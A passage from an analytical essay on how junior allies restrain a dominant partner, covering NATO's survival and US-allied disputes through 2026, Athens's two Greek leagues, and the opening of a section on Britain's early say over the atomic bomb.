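| US share of members' defence spending | about 61% | about 64% | about 69% | about 62% |

The spending shares come from NATO's published figures, and the last one is an estimate for 2025. They count the whole American defence budget, including forces in the Pacific, so they overstate what the United States spends on defending Europe. The latest troop figure is from Infokava's *Rubio warns at NATO of rising risk the war will spread*.

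Mearsheimer was right that most American troops would go home, and nearly four fifths had left by 2014. But the rest stayed, and no two NATO members have gone to war with each other since he wrote. Waltz gave no date for NATO's disappearance, so his prediction can't strictly be proved wrong. In 2000 he acknowledged that he had expected NATO to dwindle and eventually disappear, and argued that in a sense it had, because it no longer guaranteed its members against any particular enemy. But Poland had joined the year before largely for protection against Russia.

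Such forecasts were not new. In *Why NATO Endures*, Thies (2009) observes that someone has declared the alliance in crisis almost every year since 1949, and complains that nobody who uses the word defines it well enough for others to check the claim. Predictions of decline have the same problem. NATO did decline if the measure is the number of American troops, but not if it is whether the allies kept acting together, since NATO fought its first wars after the Soviet Union had gone.

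### Why the alliance survived

One explanation is that the allies had built institutions they could use for other purposes. Robert McCalla, Celeste Wallander and Robert Keohane developed versions of it between 1996 and 2000. Wallander separates assets that were useful only against the Soviet Union from general ones, such as joint headquarters, common procedures and regular consultation. If she is right, NATO should have shed the first kind and reused the second, which is roughly what happened. The allies cut the staff of their joint commands from about 22,000 at the end of the Cold War to fewer than 7,000 by the late 2010s, and used those commands to run peacekeeping in Bosnia and Kosovo, a job nobody had designed them for.

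But the Warsaw Pact also had a joint command, and its members dissolved it in 1991. *Alliances as Institutions* (Rafferty 2000) tries to explain the difference. In this model, the fate of an institutionalised alliance depends on whether it performs well and whether its members have become attached to it for its own sake. If both are true, the alliance takes on new tasks, as NATO did. If it performs well but its members feel little attachment, it carries on unchanged. If it performs badly but its members are attached to it, they scale it back, and if neither is true, they leave. However, attachment is hard to observe except by seeing whether members stay, which weakens the explanation. Leeds and Savun found that alliances with close peacetime coordination were more likely to end in a breach, which is another reason not to assume that headquarters alone hold allies together.

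Thies attributes NATO's survival mainly to democracy. The allies of earlier centuries were rivals who feared each other and often deserted for a better offer. Democracies, he argues, don't fear each other and want their partners to grow stronger. Elections also replace leaders who have quarrelled, so a government that can't get an agreement now can hope to get it later, and no elected leader wants to be known for wrecking NATO. If Thies is right, disputes inside NATO should be frequent but stop short of a rupture, which was a fair description until recently.

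Democracy can't be the whole explanation, however. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO, and Greece and Turkey both remained members under military rule. New Zealand was an established democracy when it barred nuclear-armed ships from its ports in the 1980s. In 1986 the United States suspended its promise to defend New Zealand under ANZUS, their joint treaty with Australia. The two countries stayed friendly, which fits Thies's claim about fear, but New Zealand still lost American protection because it had refused its senior ally.

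Walt names three things that can help an alliance survive such strains: a strong leader that discourages defection, extensive institutionalisation and a shared sense of identity. NATO had all three, so its survival can't show which mattered most. ANZUS was less institutionalised than NATO but had a good deal of shared identity, and its strong leader, the United States, chose to punish New Zealand for dissenting rather than keep it in the alliance.

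A fourth explanation is that Washington wanted to keep its influence in Europe. Waltz adopted it in 2000, arguing that powerful states keep institutions alive to serve their own interests. A draft Pentagon planning document that leaked in 1992 supports him, since it called for preventing purely European security arrangements that would undermine NATO. When Britain and France proposed a European defence capability in 1998, the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, warned them not to duplicate what NATO did. Many Europeans also wanted the Americans to stay. After Germany reunited in 1990, they again wanted the reassurance about it that *American Alliances and the Long Peace* describes.

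Finally, as Duffield notes, the Russian threat never quite went away, and Russia's neighbours remembered Soviet rule. If threat holds NATO together, the allies closest to Russia should value it most, and its cohesion should rise and fall with the danger from Russia. American troop numbers in Europe roughly followed this pattern, falling until Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and rising to about 100,000 after its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

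The 1990s are the best period for telling these explanations apart, because Russia was at its weakest. If threat alone had held NATO together, forces would have shrunk and interest in the alliance would have faded. Forces did shrink, but interest did not fade. The existing headquarters made NATO easier to maintain, the United States wanted it, and Eastern European countries were eager to join. Each of these probably mattered, but a single case can't show how much. After 2014, the threat from Russia alone was enough reason to stay together.

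So NATO is a weaker test of what happens after victory than it first appears, because it has never had to survive the permanent disappearance of its enemy. The Soviet Union collapsed without being disarmed, and Russia became dangerous again within a generation. Phillips and Wolford would expect partners' promises to remain believable in that situation.

### Does the alliance bind its leader?

Ikenberry counts NATO's survival as evidence for his theory of self-restraint. In his account, NATO constrained the United States as well as its allies. American forces in Europe worked under joint plans, allied officers served in the same headquarters, and a permanent council let the other governments state their views regularly. He argues that these arrangements made American power more predictable, so when the Soviet Union collapsed, the allies had no need to arm against the remaining superpower.

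Ikenberry's critics doubt that institutions can restrain the most powerful member, since nobody can force it to respect them. Randall Schweller made this kind of argument in a 2001 review of Ikenberry's book, and thought the rivalry with the Soviet Union explained American conduct after 1945 better than institutions did. On this view, the United States follows NATO's procedures when it gives up little by doing so.

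Both sides would expect plenty of consultation. They disagree about what the United States does when its allies oppose something it wants to do and could do alone. If Ikenberry is right, it would sometimes give in, because keeping its allies' trust is worth more to it than getting its way. Much the same prediction follows from Thies's claim that democracies need one another's approval for their foreign policies. If the critics are right, the United States would go ahead without its allies.

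### Bosnia and Kosovo

Allied refusals probably had their greatest effect in Bosnia. In May 1993 Secretary of State Warren Christopher toured European capitals to propose lifting the United Nations arms embargo on the Bosnian government and bombing the Bosnian Serbs. Britain and France refused because the Serbs could retaliate against their soldiers in the UN peacekeeping force. The United States, which had no troops on the ground, dropped the plan.

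The Europeans had unusually strong leverage. If they had pulled their soldiers out, President Clinton would have had to honour a promise to send American ground troops to help evacuate the force, which he badly wanted to avoid. Under an arrangement known as the "dual key", NATO air strikes also needed approval from both NATO and the UN, whose officials seldom gave it.

The United States worked around parts of the refusal. In 1994 it chose not to object when Iran sent arms to the Bosnians through Croatia, and that November it stopped helping to enforce the embargo against Bosnia. But it did not begin the bombing campaign it had proposed until August 1995. By then the Serbs had taken hundreds of peacekeepers hostage and murdered about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica, the allies had changed their minds, and the UN had moved its most exposed soldiers out of reach. The refusal successfully checked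 American conduct for more than two years, but it also delayed an intervention that might have saved many lives.

During NATO's 78-day air war against Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, the allies had a say over individual targets. NATO's council of members approved broad categories of targets, and national governments then reviewed the more sensitive ones. France objected to striking several bridges in Belgrade, and President Jacques Chirac later took credit for their survival. Britain could object to missions flown from British airfields. American generals complained that the reviews slowed the campaign and spared important targets, which is fairly good evidence that the allies' refusals kept the generals from fighting as they wanted.

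Yet the United States supplied about 700 of the roughly 1,000 aircraft, and it planned its stealth aircraft missions and some of its cruise missile strikes through a separate American chain of command. France protested afterwards that part of the war had taken place outside NATO's control. The campaign's worst mistake, the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, came from that separate chain. An American B-2 bomber hit a target that the CIA had proposed and that the allies never had a chance to question.

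In June 1999, just after NATO's bombing ended, Russian troops reached the airfield at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, before NATO troops did. General Wesley Clark, NATO's American commander, ordered British General Mike Jackson to block the runways. Jackson refused, saying that he was not going to start a third world war. The British government supported him, and the US government let the matter drop. Britain could refuse because the soldiers there were under a British officer's command.

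The allies' veto over targets also encouraged the United States to use NATO less. Many American officials concluded that they should not fight another war by committee. When the allies offered help after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States ran the opening campaign in Afghanistan itself, with partners it chose.

### Iraq, Bucharest and Libya

In 2003 France and Germany led the opposition to the invasion of Iraq. France threatened to veto a UN resolution authorising force, so the United States and Britain withdrew the draft and invaded without it. NATO also got around the opposition to defence planning for Turkey. France and Germany could keep the UN and NATO from approving the war, but they couldn't prevent it.

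Germany could have done more to hinder the invasion. It opposed the war but let the United States keep moving troops and equipment through its German bases, which German soldiers even helped guard. Closing the bases wouldn't have stopped the invasion, but it would have made it slower and more expensive. Germany evidently thought the damage to the alliance would be too great. An ally may choose not to use its leverage over the alliance's leader because it needs the leader more than the leader needs it.

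On 1 March 2003, Turkey's parliament failed by three votes to approve a plan to let about 62,000 American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, despite the promise of billions of dollars in aid. The United States gave up its planned northern ground invasion and sent the division meant for it to Kuwait instead. Turkey's refusal changed how the war began more than French and German objections did, but the war still went ahead and the Iraqi government fell within weeks.

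The allies more clearly succeeded in restraining the United States at the Bucharest summit of 2008. President George W. Bush publicly pressed them to give Ukraine and Georgia a Membership Action Plan, the usual last stage before joining NATO. Germany and France refused, and neither Ukraine nor Georgia received one. Bush could not proceed without them because every ally must approve a new member. He did obtain a declaration that both countries would eventually join, but it set no date. Whether the refusal was wise is still disputed.

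In Libya in 2011, the European allies depended on the United States. Britain and France wanted to intervene against Muammar Gaddafi, while the Obama administration hesitated before joining. Germany abstained on the UN resolution that authorised force and stayed out of the operation without blocking it in NATO. After the first days, the United States handed over most of the bombing but continued to provide most of the refuelling and surveillance. Several European air forces ran short of precision bombs. The American defence secretary, Robert Gates, complained that every ally had voted for the mission, but fewer than half were taking part and fewer than a third were willing to strike targets.

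The Europeans had succeeded in influencing Washington's decision to fight through persuasion, but they would have had great trouble conducting the same campaign if it had refused. NATO's consensus rule hides how much more the allies depended on the United States, which could often act without them, for any large operation.

These cases support the critics more often than Ikenberry, but the United States did not always do as it liked. It gave way in Bosnia, where the allies' soldiers were at risk, and at Bucharest, where it needed their signatures. It changed its plans when Turkey withheld its territory. Over Iraq, France and Germany withheld little besides their approval, which the United States turned out not to need. Ikenberry himself criticized American policy in those years as a threat to the bargain he had described, which suggests that the bargain relied heavily on Washington continuing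 to think it worthwhile.

### A smaller American commitment

Under heavy pressure from President Trump, the allies promised in The Hague in June 2025 to spend 5 percent of national income on defence and security by 2035, with 3.5 percent for core military needs and the rest for related items such as infrastructure. Spain signed but insisted it could meet its military obligations for much less. Hungary, often an awkward ally, restated the 5 percent promise at a meeting of foreign ministers in December 2026, according to Infostart's *NATO-ügyi közléssel érkezett Orbán Anita* (2026).

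At the Ankara summit in July 2026, the allies announced that the European members and Canada had raised their core defence spending by more than $139 billion in the previous year (Donmez, 2026, *NATO reaffirms alliance unity, collective defense in Ankara declaration*). They reaffirmed an "ironclad commitment" to collective defence and pledged €70 billion in military aid to Ukraine for 2026. They also agreed to adopt AI models and build a shared "warfighting cloud", which could deepen the other members' dependence on the United States if American companies supply most of the technology.

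The mood in Ankara was less harmonious than the declaration. *NATO's 'Tremendous Unity' And Other Takeaways From The Summit In Turkey* reports that Trump began by attacking Spain over its spending and other allies for refusing to help in the American war against Iran, but that by evening he and the other leaders were talking about unity.

Higher defence spending has not guaranteed allies a steady American presence. Delegates from Poland and the Baltic states, the only allies that had already reached the five per cent spending target, came to Ankara wearing "five per cent club" badges. The Straits Times' *Quiet US pullback in Eastern Europe sparks wider allied worries* reports that Estonia's defence minister had just disclosed that several hundred American soldiers had quietly left, with no word on whether others would replace them.

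In *Europes crumbling defenses*, three former Pentagon officials, Miller, Edelman and Slocombe, describe much larger reductions. They say the Pentagon has told the allies that it plans to withdraw a third of its F-15E and F-16 fighters in Europe, all eight refuelling tankers and 15 of 26 maritime patrol aircraft. The tankers matter especially, because refuelling was one of the things the Europeans could not supply for themselves over Libya. The three strongly oppose the policy, but the administration itself openly wants Europe to take primary responsibility for its own conventional defence, under the slogan "NATO 3.0".

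In June 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a six-month review of American forces in Europe, but officials have since postponed the result until 2027. Fakti.bg's *US postpones decision on its troops in Europe until 2027* cites a Bloomberg report that allies now expect a cut of about 5,000 troops, after early talk of 25,000. Infokava cites European diplomats who put the figure at 5,000 to 10,000, and reports that nobody has made a final decision.

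American law makes it difficult for a president to withdraw from Europe. In December 2025 Congress restricted any lasting reduction below 76,000 troops there unless the administration certifies that it has met certain conditions, and an earlier law bars the president from leaving NATO without the approval of the Senate or an act of Congress. These laws give some support to Ikenberry's claim that democratic institutions make a leading state's promises more durable, but they don't give the allies any say over what the United States does.

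A model by Wolford and colleagues can help explain how a less certain commitment affects deterrence. In it, a great power and any number of smaller partners defend an existing settlement against one challenger. Each defender knows how bad a war would be for itself, but not how bad it would be for the others. Cooperation can fail because partners leave the fighting to someone else, or because nobody is sure who else would fight. How far the great power dominates the coalition determines which of these problems does more harm, and whether adding members strengthens or weakens deterrence. Adding military capability has the opposite effect to adding members. If the model is right, NATO can't assume that enlargement and rearmament will both make it safer.

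More uncertainty about the great power's willingness to fight can weaken a commitment that looked solid, but it can also strengthen one that looked empty. Suppose a great power will fight if its losses from a war would be below 10. If everyone knows the losses would be between 5 and 9, it will certainly fight. If the range widens to between 1 and 13, with every value equally likely, the average is still 7, but the chance that it fights falls to 75 percent. A challenger then has more reason to test the commitment. Now suppose the range is initially 11 to 15, so nobody expects the great power to fight. Widening it to between 7 and 19 leaves the average at 13 but raises the chance that it fights to 25 percent.

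European allies had long treated the American commitment as solid, so by this reasoning new doubts about it are dangerous. Wolford and colleagues use the full model to examine why American allies in Europe and East Asia responded differently to Trump's first election in 2016. They argue that partners contribute less when the great power is more willing to fight. The recent rise in European defense spending fits this argument, but it is weak evidence for the model because Russia's war would have pushed spending up anyway.

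The allies may gain some independence from this, because they can withhold forces that they own and command. A Europe with its own tankers and surveillance aircraft could have fought in Libya without American help, and it could refuse future American requests with less fear of the consequences. But these forces will take years to build, and until then the allies must cope with a reduced American presence without having gained that independence.

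### Greenland and the bases

Trump's demand for Greenland, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark, was the most direct challenge by the United States to another NATO member since the alliance was founded. He had wanted to acquire the island since 2019, and in his second term he threatened to seize it. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, warned that a takeover would end the alliance, and other European governments stepped up military exercises on the island and sent money. The United States, Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement on 22 September 2026, as *Trump signs US-Denmark-Greenland agreement to bolster Arctic security after prolonged tensions* (Amiri and Keaten, 2026) reports in its account of the dispute.

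The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* reaffirms Danish sovereignty. It lets the United States expand its existing base at Pituffik and establish new defence areas at Narsarsuaq and Mestersvig. Any party can propose more, but the details require mutual agreement, which lets the parties check one another, at least on paper. If a joint committee can't settle the details within 90 days, the matter goes to deputy ministers and then to ministers.

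CBS News' *Trump signs Greenland deal giving U.S. broad military authority on the island* reports that Trump told the UN the deal gave the United States "permanent control over security". The agreement has no end date, but it doesn't give the United States control. Financial Express' *From annexation threat to Arctic deal* reports that Ole Waever, a political scientist in Copenhagen, considers it very close to the defence treaty that the United States and Denmark signed in 1951. The new agreement mainly adds the two named sites, provisions for an American missile defence system and tighter limits on sensitive foreign investment.

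Denmark therefore refused to give up something that the United States openly wanted and could have taken by force, and the United States has not taken it. This is stronger evidence that allies can restrain the United States than Iraq is that they cannot, because Denmark's own territory was at stake and the United States had no practical need for its permission. But it is uncertain why Trump settled. He may have been deterred by the prospect of wrecking NATO, or he may have realised that the 1951 treaty already gave the American military most of what it needed. On the day of the signing, he did not answer when reporters asked whether he had ruled out acquiring Greenland.

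The dispute is also the hardest evidence yet for Thies to explain. He wrote in 2009 that democracies do not fear one another, but in 2026 Denmark, a democracy, feared that its most powerful ally would seize its territory. His account of how such disputes end fits this one better, because the governments compromised before the breaking point, although Denmark was negotiating under threat.

The war against Iran raised a more familiar problem. The United States started it without consulting its European allies, and several of them restricted its use of their bases. The restrictions did not stop the war, but they must have caused difficulty, because the Pentagon now wants to prevent a repetition. It has sent every ally a questionnaire on, among other things, whether American forces will have unhindered use of their bases and airspace, according to Mediafax's *Raportul privind apărarea SUA îi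 îndeamnă pe aliații NATO să demonstreze*, which draws on an Associated Press report. Miller and colleagues see the questionnaire as an unspoken threat to reduce American protection for allies who give the wrong answers.

Permission to use bases is among the few checks on the United States that have had practical effects since 1990, as when Turkey refused it in 2003. If allies promise access in advance, they can no longer judge each war as it arises. Washington would then have even more control over decisions about wars outside Europe, without any change to the treaty.

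### Cohesion and checks

NATO has outlived the Soviet Union by 35 years, so the pessimists of the early 1990s were wrong about its cohesion. Its members have sustained it with new money and, in Afghanistan, with soldiers' lives. As of December 2026, they are less united than they were a few years ago, mainly because the United States says it wants to do less, but the alliance is still far from breaking up. A senior American official quoted by Infokava expected no big changes in troop numbers, and the European allies are rearming inside NATO rather than against the United States. Much of this cohesion is due to a renewed Russian threat, so NATO's history gives little assurance that an alliance will last if its rival never recovers.

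NATO's members have a much weaker record of restraining the United States. They did so when it needed their soldiers, territory or signatures, and seldom otherwise. Greenland may be an exception, if Trump held back out of concern for the alliance itself. Nothing since 1990 suggests that shared democracy or regular meetings are enough to stop an American president who has decided on war.

The allies can also lose influence by not using rights they still have. Under Article 4 of the treaty, a member that feels threatened can ask for consultations. Russia threatened Bulgaria, Romania and Poland during 2026, and its drones crossed into the alliance's eastern territory. Yet diplomats told Infokava's sources that uncertainty about American support was discouraging European governments from requesting consultations.

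## How did Athens turn a victorious alliance into an empire?

NATO's members have restrained the United States mainly when it needed something from them. Athens's allies gradually gave up what Athens needed from them, and most became its subjects.

In 480 and 479 BC, Greek cities under Spartan command defeated a Persian invasion. Greeks from the Aegean islands and coasts soon came to hate the Spartan commander Pausanias, and in 478 they asked Athens to lead them instead. Historians call their new alliance the Delian League, after the island of Delos, where its council met and its treasurers kept the money. According to Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War*, its declared aim was to take revenge on the Persian king by ravaging his land. The members were independent at first and made decisions in a common council, but the Athenians decided which cities would send ships and which would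 pay money, and they created the office of treasurer to receive the payments. The payments were first set at 460 talents a year.

A talent was about 26 kilograms of silver, roughly the cost of building a trireme, the standard warship of the time. A trireme had a crew of about 200. Unz (1985), in *The Surplus of the Athenian Phoros*, thinks each man probably earned half a drachma a day, or half a talent a month for the whole ship. At that rate, 460 talents would have paid the crews of 200 triremes for about four and a half months.

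### Naxos and Thasos

When the island of Naxos tried to leave the League in about 470 BC, the Athenians besieged it and forced it back in. Thucydides calls this the first time Athens broke the terms of the alliance by subjugating a member, and adds that the other members later suffered the same fate one by one.

Persia was still dangerous when Athens began to coerce its allies. The League's greatest victory came a few years later, probably around 466, at the river Eurymedon in what is now southern Turkey. Thucydides reports that the Athenian general Cimon won on land and at sea on the same day and captured or destroyed 200 Phoenician ships that were fighting for Persia. The victory removed the allies' best reason for putting up with this coercion.

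In 465 the island of Thasos revolted in a dispute with Athens over markets and a mine on the mainland opposite. The quarrel had nothing to do with Persia. Plutarch, writing more than five centuries later, says that Cimon beat the Thasians at sea and captured 33 of their ships (*Life of Cimon*, 14). The Thasians appealed to Sparta, which secretly promised to invade Athenian territory, but an earthquake and a revolt of its serfs kept its army at home. Thasos surrendered after more than two years and lost its walls, its fleet and the mine. Unz estimates that the siege cost at least 1,500 to 2,000 talents, which would be more than three years of tribute at the original rate.

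### Money instead of ships

Thucydides blames the allies themselves for the failure of such revolts. Many disliked long service away from home, so they arranged to pay money instead of sending ships. Athens spent the money on its own navy. When one of these allies later revolted, it faced a fleet it had helped pay for and lacked the equipment and experience to fight.

In Plutarch's *Life of Cimon*, other Athenian generals prosecute allied cities that fail to send men and ships, but Cimon lets the allies stay at home and give money or empty ships instead. He then uses their money to pay large numbers of Athenians to serve at sea in rotation, which makes the Athenians "lords of their own paymasters". Cimon's personal role is uncertain. Blackman (1969), in *The Athenian Navy and Allied Naval Contributions in the Pentecontaetia*, points out that Plutarch credits Pericles with the naval training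 in another biography, and suspects that Plutarch exaggerated the role of whichever man he was writing about.

Blackman also suggests a better reason than laziness for the allies' choice. They had built many of their ships shortly before 480, and a well-maintained trireme probably lasted a little over 20 years unless a storm or enemy sank it. In the 460s and 450s, many cities would have had to replace most of their fleet at about the same time. By then the Persian threat had receded, and plunder was less likely to cover the cost of a campaign. A fixed yearly payment may well have looked like a bargain. But it meant that money a city would mostly have spent on its own shipbuilders and rowers went to Athenian ones instead.

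The exchange shifted the balance of power quickly, because each ship an ally gave up shrank the allies' fleet and helped pay for Athens's. Blackman guesses that at first the allies together owed at most 200 ships and Athens perhaps 150. If Athens used the money to add one ship for each ship an ally gave up, both sides would have 175 after 25 exchanges. One more exchange would give Athens a larger fleet than all its allies combined. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a member stronger than all the others combined can push them aside alone.

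The exchange was less exact in practice, because a talent a year would build a trireme and then pay its crew for only about two months each year, and some of the money went into savings. Still, Unz thinks that cities switching from ships to money had probably added between 15 and 65 talents to the yearly tribute by 454. If each talent replaced one ship, as Blackman finds plausible, 26 exchanges would have added 26 talents, which is well within that range.

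Each ally made this choice for itself, but it also weakened the others, because a city that kept its ships had fewer partners to turn to if Athens threatened it. In 428, envoys from Mytilene, the main city on the island of Lesbos, made a similar complaint in a speech that Thucydides includes in the third book of his history. They said that the council had too many voters for the allies to unite in their own defence, and that Athens had used the stronger members to help subdue the weaker ones first. The envoys were asking Sparta to support their revolt, so they had reason to make Athens look bad, and Thucydides probably chose many of the words himself.

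However, the order of events broadly supports them. According to Blackman, only Lesbos, Chios and Samos still sent ships regularly after 450. Samos revolted in 440 and lost its fleet the next year. Mytilene and most of the rest of Lesbos lost theirs in 427, which left only Chios and the small city of Methymna.

### Tribute without a war

In 454 BC the Persians destroyed an Athenian and allied force that had gone to support a revolt in Egypt. At about the same time, the Athenians moved the League's treasury from Delos to Athens. The danger of a Persian raid was a plausible reason. Plutarch says the Samians had proposed such a move, so at least one strong ally may have welcomed it. From then on Athens gave a sixtieth of the tribute to the goddess Athena and had the amounts carved in stone. There is no clear record of the common council meeting after the move.

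Around 449 Athens and Persia stopped fighting. Later Greek writers describe a formal treaty, the Peace of Callias, under which the Persian king agreed to keep his warships out of the Aegean. Historians still disagree about whether it was real. Thucydides never mentions it, although it would have been one of the most important events of the period, and the earliest clear reference dates from about 380. The fourth-century historian Theopompus called the inscribed text a forgery because it used an alphabet that Athens did not officially adopt until 403. Historians who accept the treaty reply that the Athenians could have inscribed a new copy of an old agreement, and that large-scale fighting did stop.

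Unz treats the treaty as real and argues that it removed the League's purpose. Even if the two sides had simply stopped fighting without a treaty, the allies were still paying for a war that was over. A year may be missing from the stone records at about this point, and some historians think Athens briefly suspended the tribute. If so, it soon started collecting again.

By then the League had saved about 5,000 talents. Pericles, the city's leading politician, persuaded the Athenians to spend the money on the Parthenon and other public buildings. In the *Life of Pericles*, Plutarch has him tell critics that the allies supplied no horses, ships or soldiers, only money, and that as long as Athens protected them, it didn't have to account to them for the money. We can't be sure that Pericles said this, but allies that gave only money did have less power to protest. They had no ships to withhold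 from the fleet, and if they stopped paying, Athens was likely to send the fleet against them.

How much the allies paid is also disputed. Thucydides gives an average of 600 talents a year by 431, when the Peloponnesian War between Athens and Sparta began. The stone records suggest at most about 390, and historians working backwards from them estimate only 200 to 250 talents in cash for 478. Thucydides' figure for 478 is 460, and Blackman accepts the usual explanation that it included the value of the ships. Unz objects that Thucydides uses a word for money alone. He also calculates that the smaller sums could not have covered the League's wars and left a surplus of 5,000 talents. An average of 510 talents a year for 29 years comes to about 14,800, and he estimates that the League spent 10,000 or more.

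That spending figure rests on guesses about how many ships sailed and for how long, so it can't settle the matter. The answer affects how much of Athens's rise to empire the exchange of ships for money explains. If the first 460 talents were all in silver, Athens controlled a large income from the start, and the allies who later gave up their ships only added to an advantage it already had.

### Did the allies gain from Athenian rule?

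In 1954 the historian Geoffrey de Ste. Croix argued that the poor in many allied cities preferred Athenian rule because Athens supported democracies and protected them from the local rich. Other historians, including Donald Bradeen, replied that most people in these cities wanted independence under whatever constitution they could get. The allies benefited because Persian fleets stayed away, there were fewer pirates, and their citizens could earn wages by rowing in Athenian ships. But they also paid tribute, some lost land to Athenian settlers, and they had to send many serious court cases to Athens.

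The allies' behaviour after Athens lost a huge expedition in Sicily in 413 supports both sides. Chios, Miletus and several other cities revolted once a Spartan fleet could help them. On Samos, the common people overthrew the aristocrats and stayed loyal to Athens until the end of the war. Opinion evidently varied between cities, and between rich and poor within them.

Even an ally that did well under Athens had no way to stop it. The Athenians did vote to make the Samians citizens in 405, after the Spartans had captured almost the entire Athenian fleet and Athens had few other friends left. Athens surrendered the following year, and the League ended.

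### A second alliance, with written limits

By 378 BC Sparta was the state other Greeks feared, and Athens was building a new alliance against it. The Athenian assembly passed the alliance's charter in early 377, and the text survives on stone. Its stated purpose, as translated in Attic Inscriptions Online's *Decree inviting states to join the Second Athenian League, 378/7 BC*, was to make the Spartans leave the Greeks free and at peace. Each new member would keep whatever constitution it wished, pay no tribute, and receive no garrison or governor. Athenians would give up any property they held in members' territory and could not acquire more, even as security for a loan. *Greek Historical Inscriptions* (Rhodes and Osborne, 2003) describes the terms as a promise not to repeat various things Athens had done in the first alliance.

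The allies also had a separate council in which Athens had no seat. If an Athenian bought land in an ally's territory, any citizen of an allied state could report it to the council, which would sell the land, give half the proceeds to the informer and keep the rest for the allies. Anyone who proposed to annul the charter faced trial by both the Athenians and the allies, with death or exile as the penalty, whereas in the first alliance Athens had claimed the right to exile people from allied territory on its own authority. But the decree contains nothing about how the council was to work or what powers Athens had as leader.

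The alliance soon lost its enemy, Sparta. In 371 Thebes, one of the alliance's earliest members, crushed the Spartan army at Leuctra, and by 369 Athens was allied with Sparta against Thebes. The Athenians kept their alliance anyway, though they did not consistently respect its terms.

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| No tribute | Members were paying "contributions" by 373 at the latest |
| No Athenian property in members' territory | Apparently kept for the members named on the stone, though Athens settled its citizens on Samos from 365 and later at Potidaea, which were not named |
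| Free choice of constitution | Broken at Corcyra in about 361, when the Athenian general Chares backed an oligarchic coup |
| No garrisons or governors | Broken by the early 350s, with a garrison on Andros and a governor at Arcesine, on Amorgos |

The contributions differed from tribute in more than name, since in at least one later case the allied council decided what a member owed. An Athenian decree of 357/6 also provided for the garrison on Andros to be paid from the contributions, in accordance with the allies' resolutions. The council had apparently approved the payment, although the charter ruled out garrisons. We don't know whether the allies wanted the soldiers there or felt unable to object. In 346 the council resolved in advance to accept whatever the Athenian assembly decided about peace with Macedon, which suggests that the council had little independence left by then.

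*Isocrates, IG ii2 43, Greek Propaganda and Imperialism* (1980) presents the alliance as soon leading to renewed Athenian imperialism. In 1981 Jack Cargill argued that Athens largely kept its word to its members and was aggressive mainly towards outsiders. Part of the dispute is over who counted as a member. The stone listing the members has about 58 names, while ancient writers give totals of 70 or 75, and the Athenians stopped adding names although there was room for more. If the promises applied only to cities on the stone, Athens could have kept every promise while ruling other places as it liked. Rhodes and Osborne doubt that the promises were formally limited in this way.

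In 357 Chios, Rhodes, Byzantium and Cos went to war with Athens, with help from Mausolus, the ruler of Caria in south-western Asia Minor. They defeated an Athenian fleet at Chios, where Chabrias, one of the generals who had built up the alliance, was killed. The next year they raided islands that belonged to Athens with about 100 ships. When Athens heard that Persia might join them with a large fleet, it made peace in 355 and recognised their independence. The other members stayed in the much weaker league until 338, when Philip II of Macedon defeated Athens and dissolved the alliance.

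The rebels accused Athens of plotting against them, but the broken promises may not have been their only reason for leaving. Demosthenes, an Athenian politician, blamed Mausolus for stirring up the revolt. Mausolus did help an oligarchy take power in Rhodes, which left the Athenian alliance but then came under Carian control.

### What the allies' power rested on

Athens treated its second set of allies better than its first. The written limits in the second alliance's charter may have restrained it, but Athens was also much weaker. In 431 it had 6,000 talents in reserve, five times what the siege of Samos had cost. Demosthenes later recalled a time when the second alliance's contributions brought in just 45 talents a year. Fourth-century Athens also had to worry about Thebes, Persia and eventually Macedon. It might have behaved much the same without a charter because it couldn't afford many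 long sieges.

The promise about land is the best evidence that the charter mattered. In the 360s Athens sent settlers to Samos and Potidaea but apparently took no land from the cities named on the stone, so weakness alone can't explain its restraint. This promise was also the most practical to enforce, because an informer stood to gain half the value of the land, while no ally could profit in the same way by reporting a garrison. Athens may have had other reasons for treating Samos differently, though, since it had captured the island from a Persian garrison and could call it a prize of war.

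Athenian democracy did little to protect the allies in either period. The assembly was unusually open, and ordinary citizens voted on sieges, tribute and treaties. But the allies could not vote, and many Athenian voters earned wages from the fleet.

A junior ally can check its leader only while it contributes something the leader cannot replace, and this fits both alliances. Athens could easily replace one city's silver with another's, and it could usually force a city that stopped paying to start again. Ships with trained crews were much harder to replace, at least until Athens had built enough of its own. The allies who gave up their ships lost their influence first, while Chios, which kept its fleet, ran its own affairs until it revolted in 412.

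A fleet alone was not enough for a revolt to succeed. Thasos and Samos both fought with their own ships and lost, because by then Athens could manage without them. The four rebels of 357 won with a joint fleet, but they faced a poorer Athens and had a foreign patron, Mausolus, whereas Sparta's promised help never reached Thasos. It is therefore hard to tell how much of their success was due to their own ships and how much to Mausolus and the threat from Persia.

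Athens led both alliances in the same sea, so these two cases cannot establish a general law. For the first alliance, historians also depend heavily on a single Athenian writer, and no full account by an ally survives. The cases do show that a common council is a weak safeguard once the leader controls the armed force, and that allies can hand over that control through a series of decisions that seem sensible. Control of the armed force by the leader also fits most of NATO's record since 1990.

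## What happened to Britain's say over the atomic bomb?

For just over four years, Britain had a written right to stop the United States from using the atomic bomb against any other country. Britain was ahead, at least in theory, when the two countries began their atomic work. By 1948 only the United States had the bomb, and Britain had agreed to give up its right. Most of the secret agreements and minutes, now public, show in unusual detail how a junior ally lost a check on a decisive technology it had helped create.

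### How Britain's lead disappeared

In March 1940 two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need 1 to 10 kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235, rather than tons. A British committee, code-named MAUD, investigated further and reported in July 1941. According to Churchill's public statement of August 1945, reproduced in Papers Past's *Britain's Part*, the committee saw a reasonable chance of producing a bomb before the war ended.

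The Americans were behind, and the head of their uranium committee had locked the British reports in a safe. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist at Birmingham, flew over in August 1941 to urge them to move faster. One American scientist recalled him saying that a bomb would cost $25 million, which Britain could not afford. The project eventually cost nearly $2 billion.

In October 1941 Roosevelt suggested to Churchill that the two countries run the work jointly. Churchill took two months to reply, and the two projects remained separate. British officials doubted that the Americans could keep a secret, although a Soviet agent in London had already passed on the MAUD report. Britain could probably have got its best terms at this point, when the Americans still had the most to learn from it.

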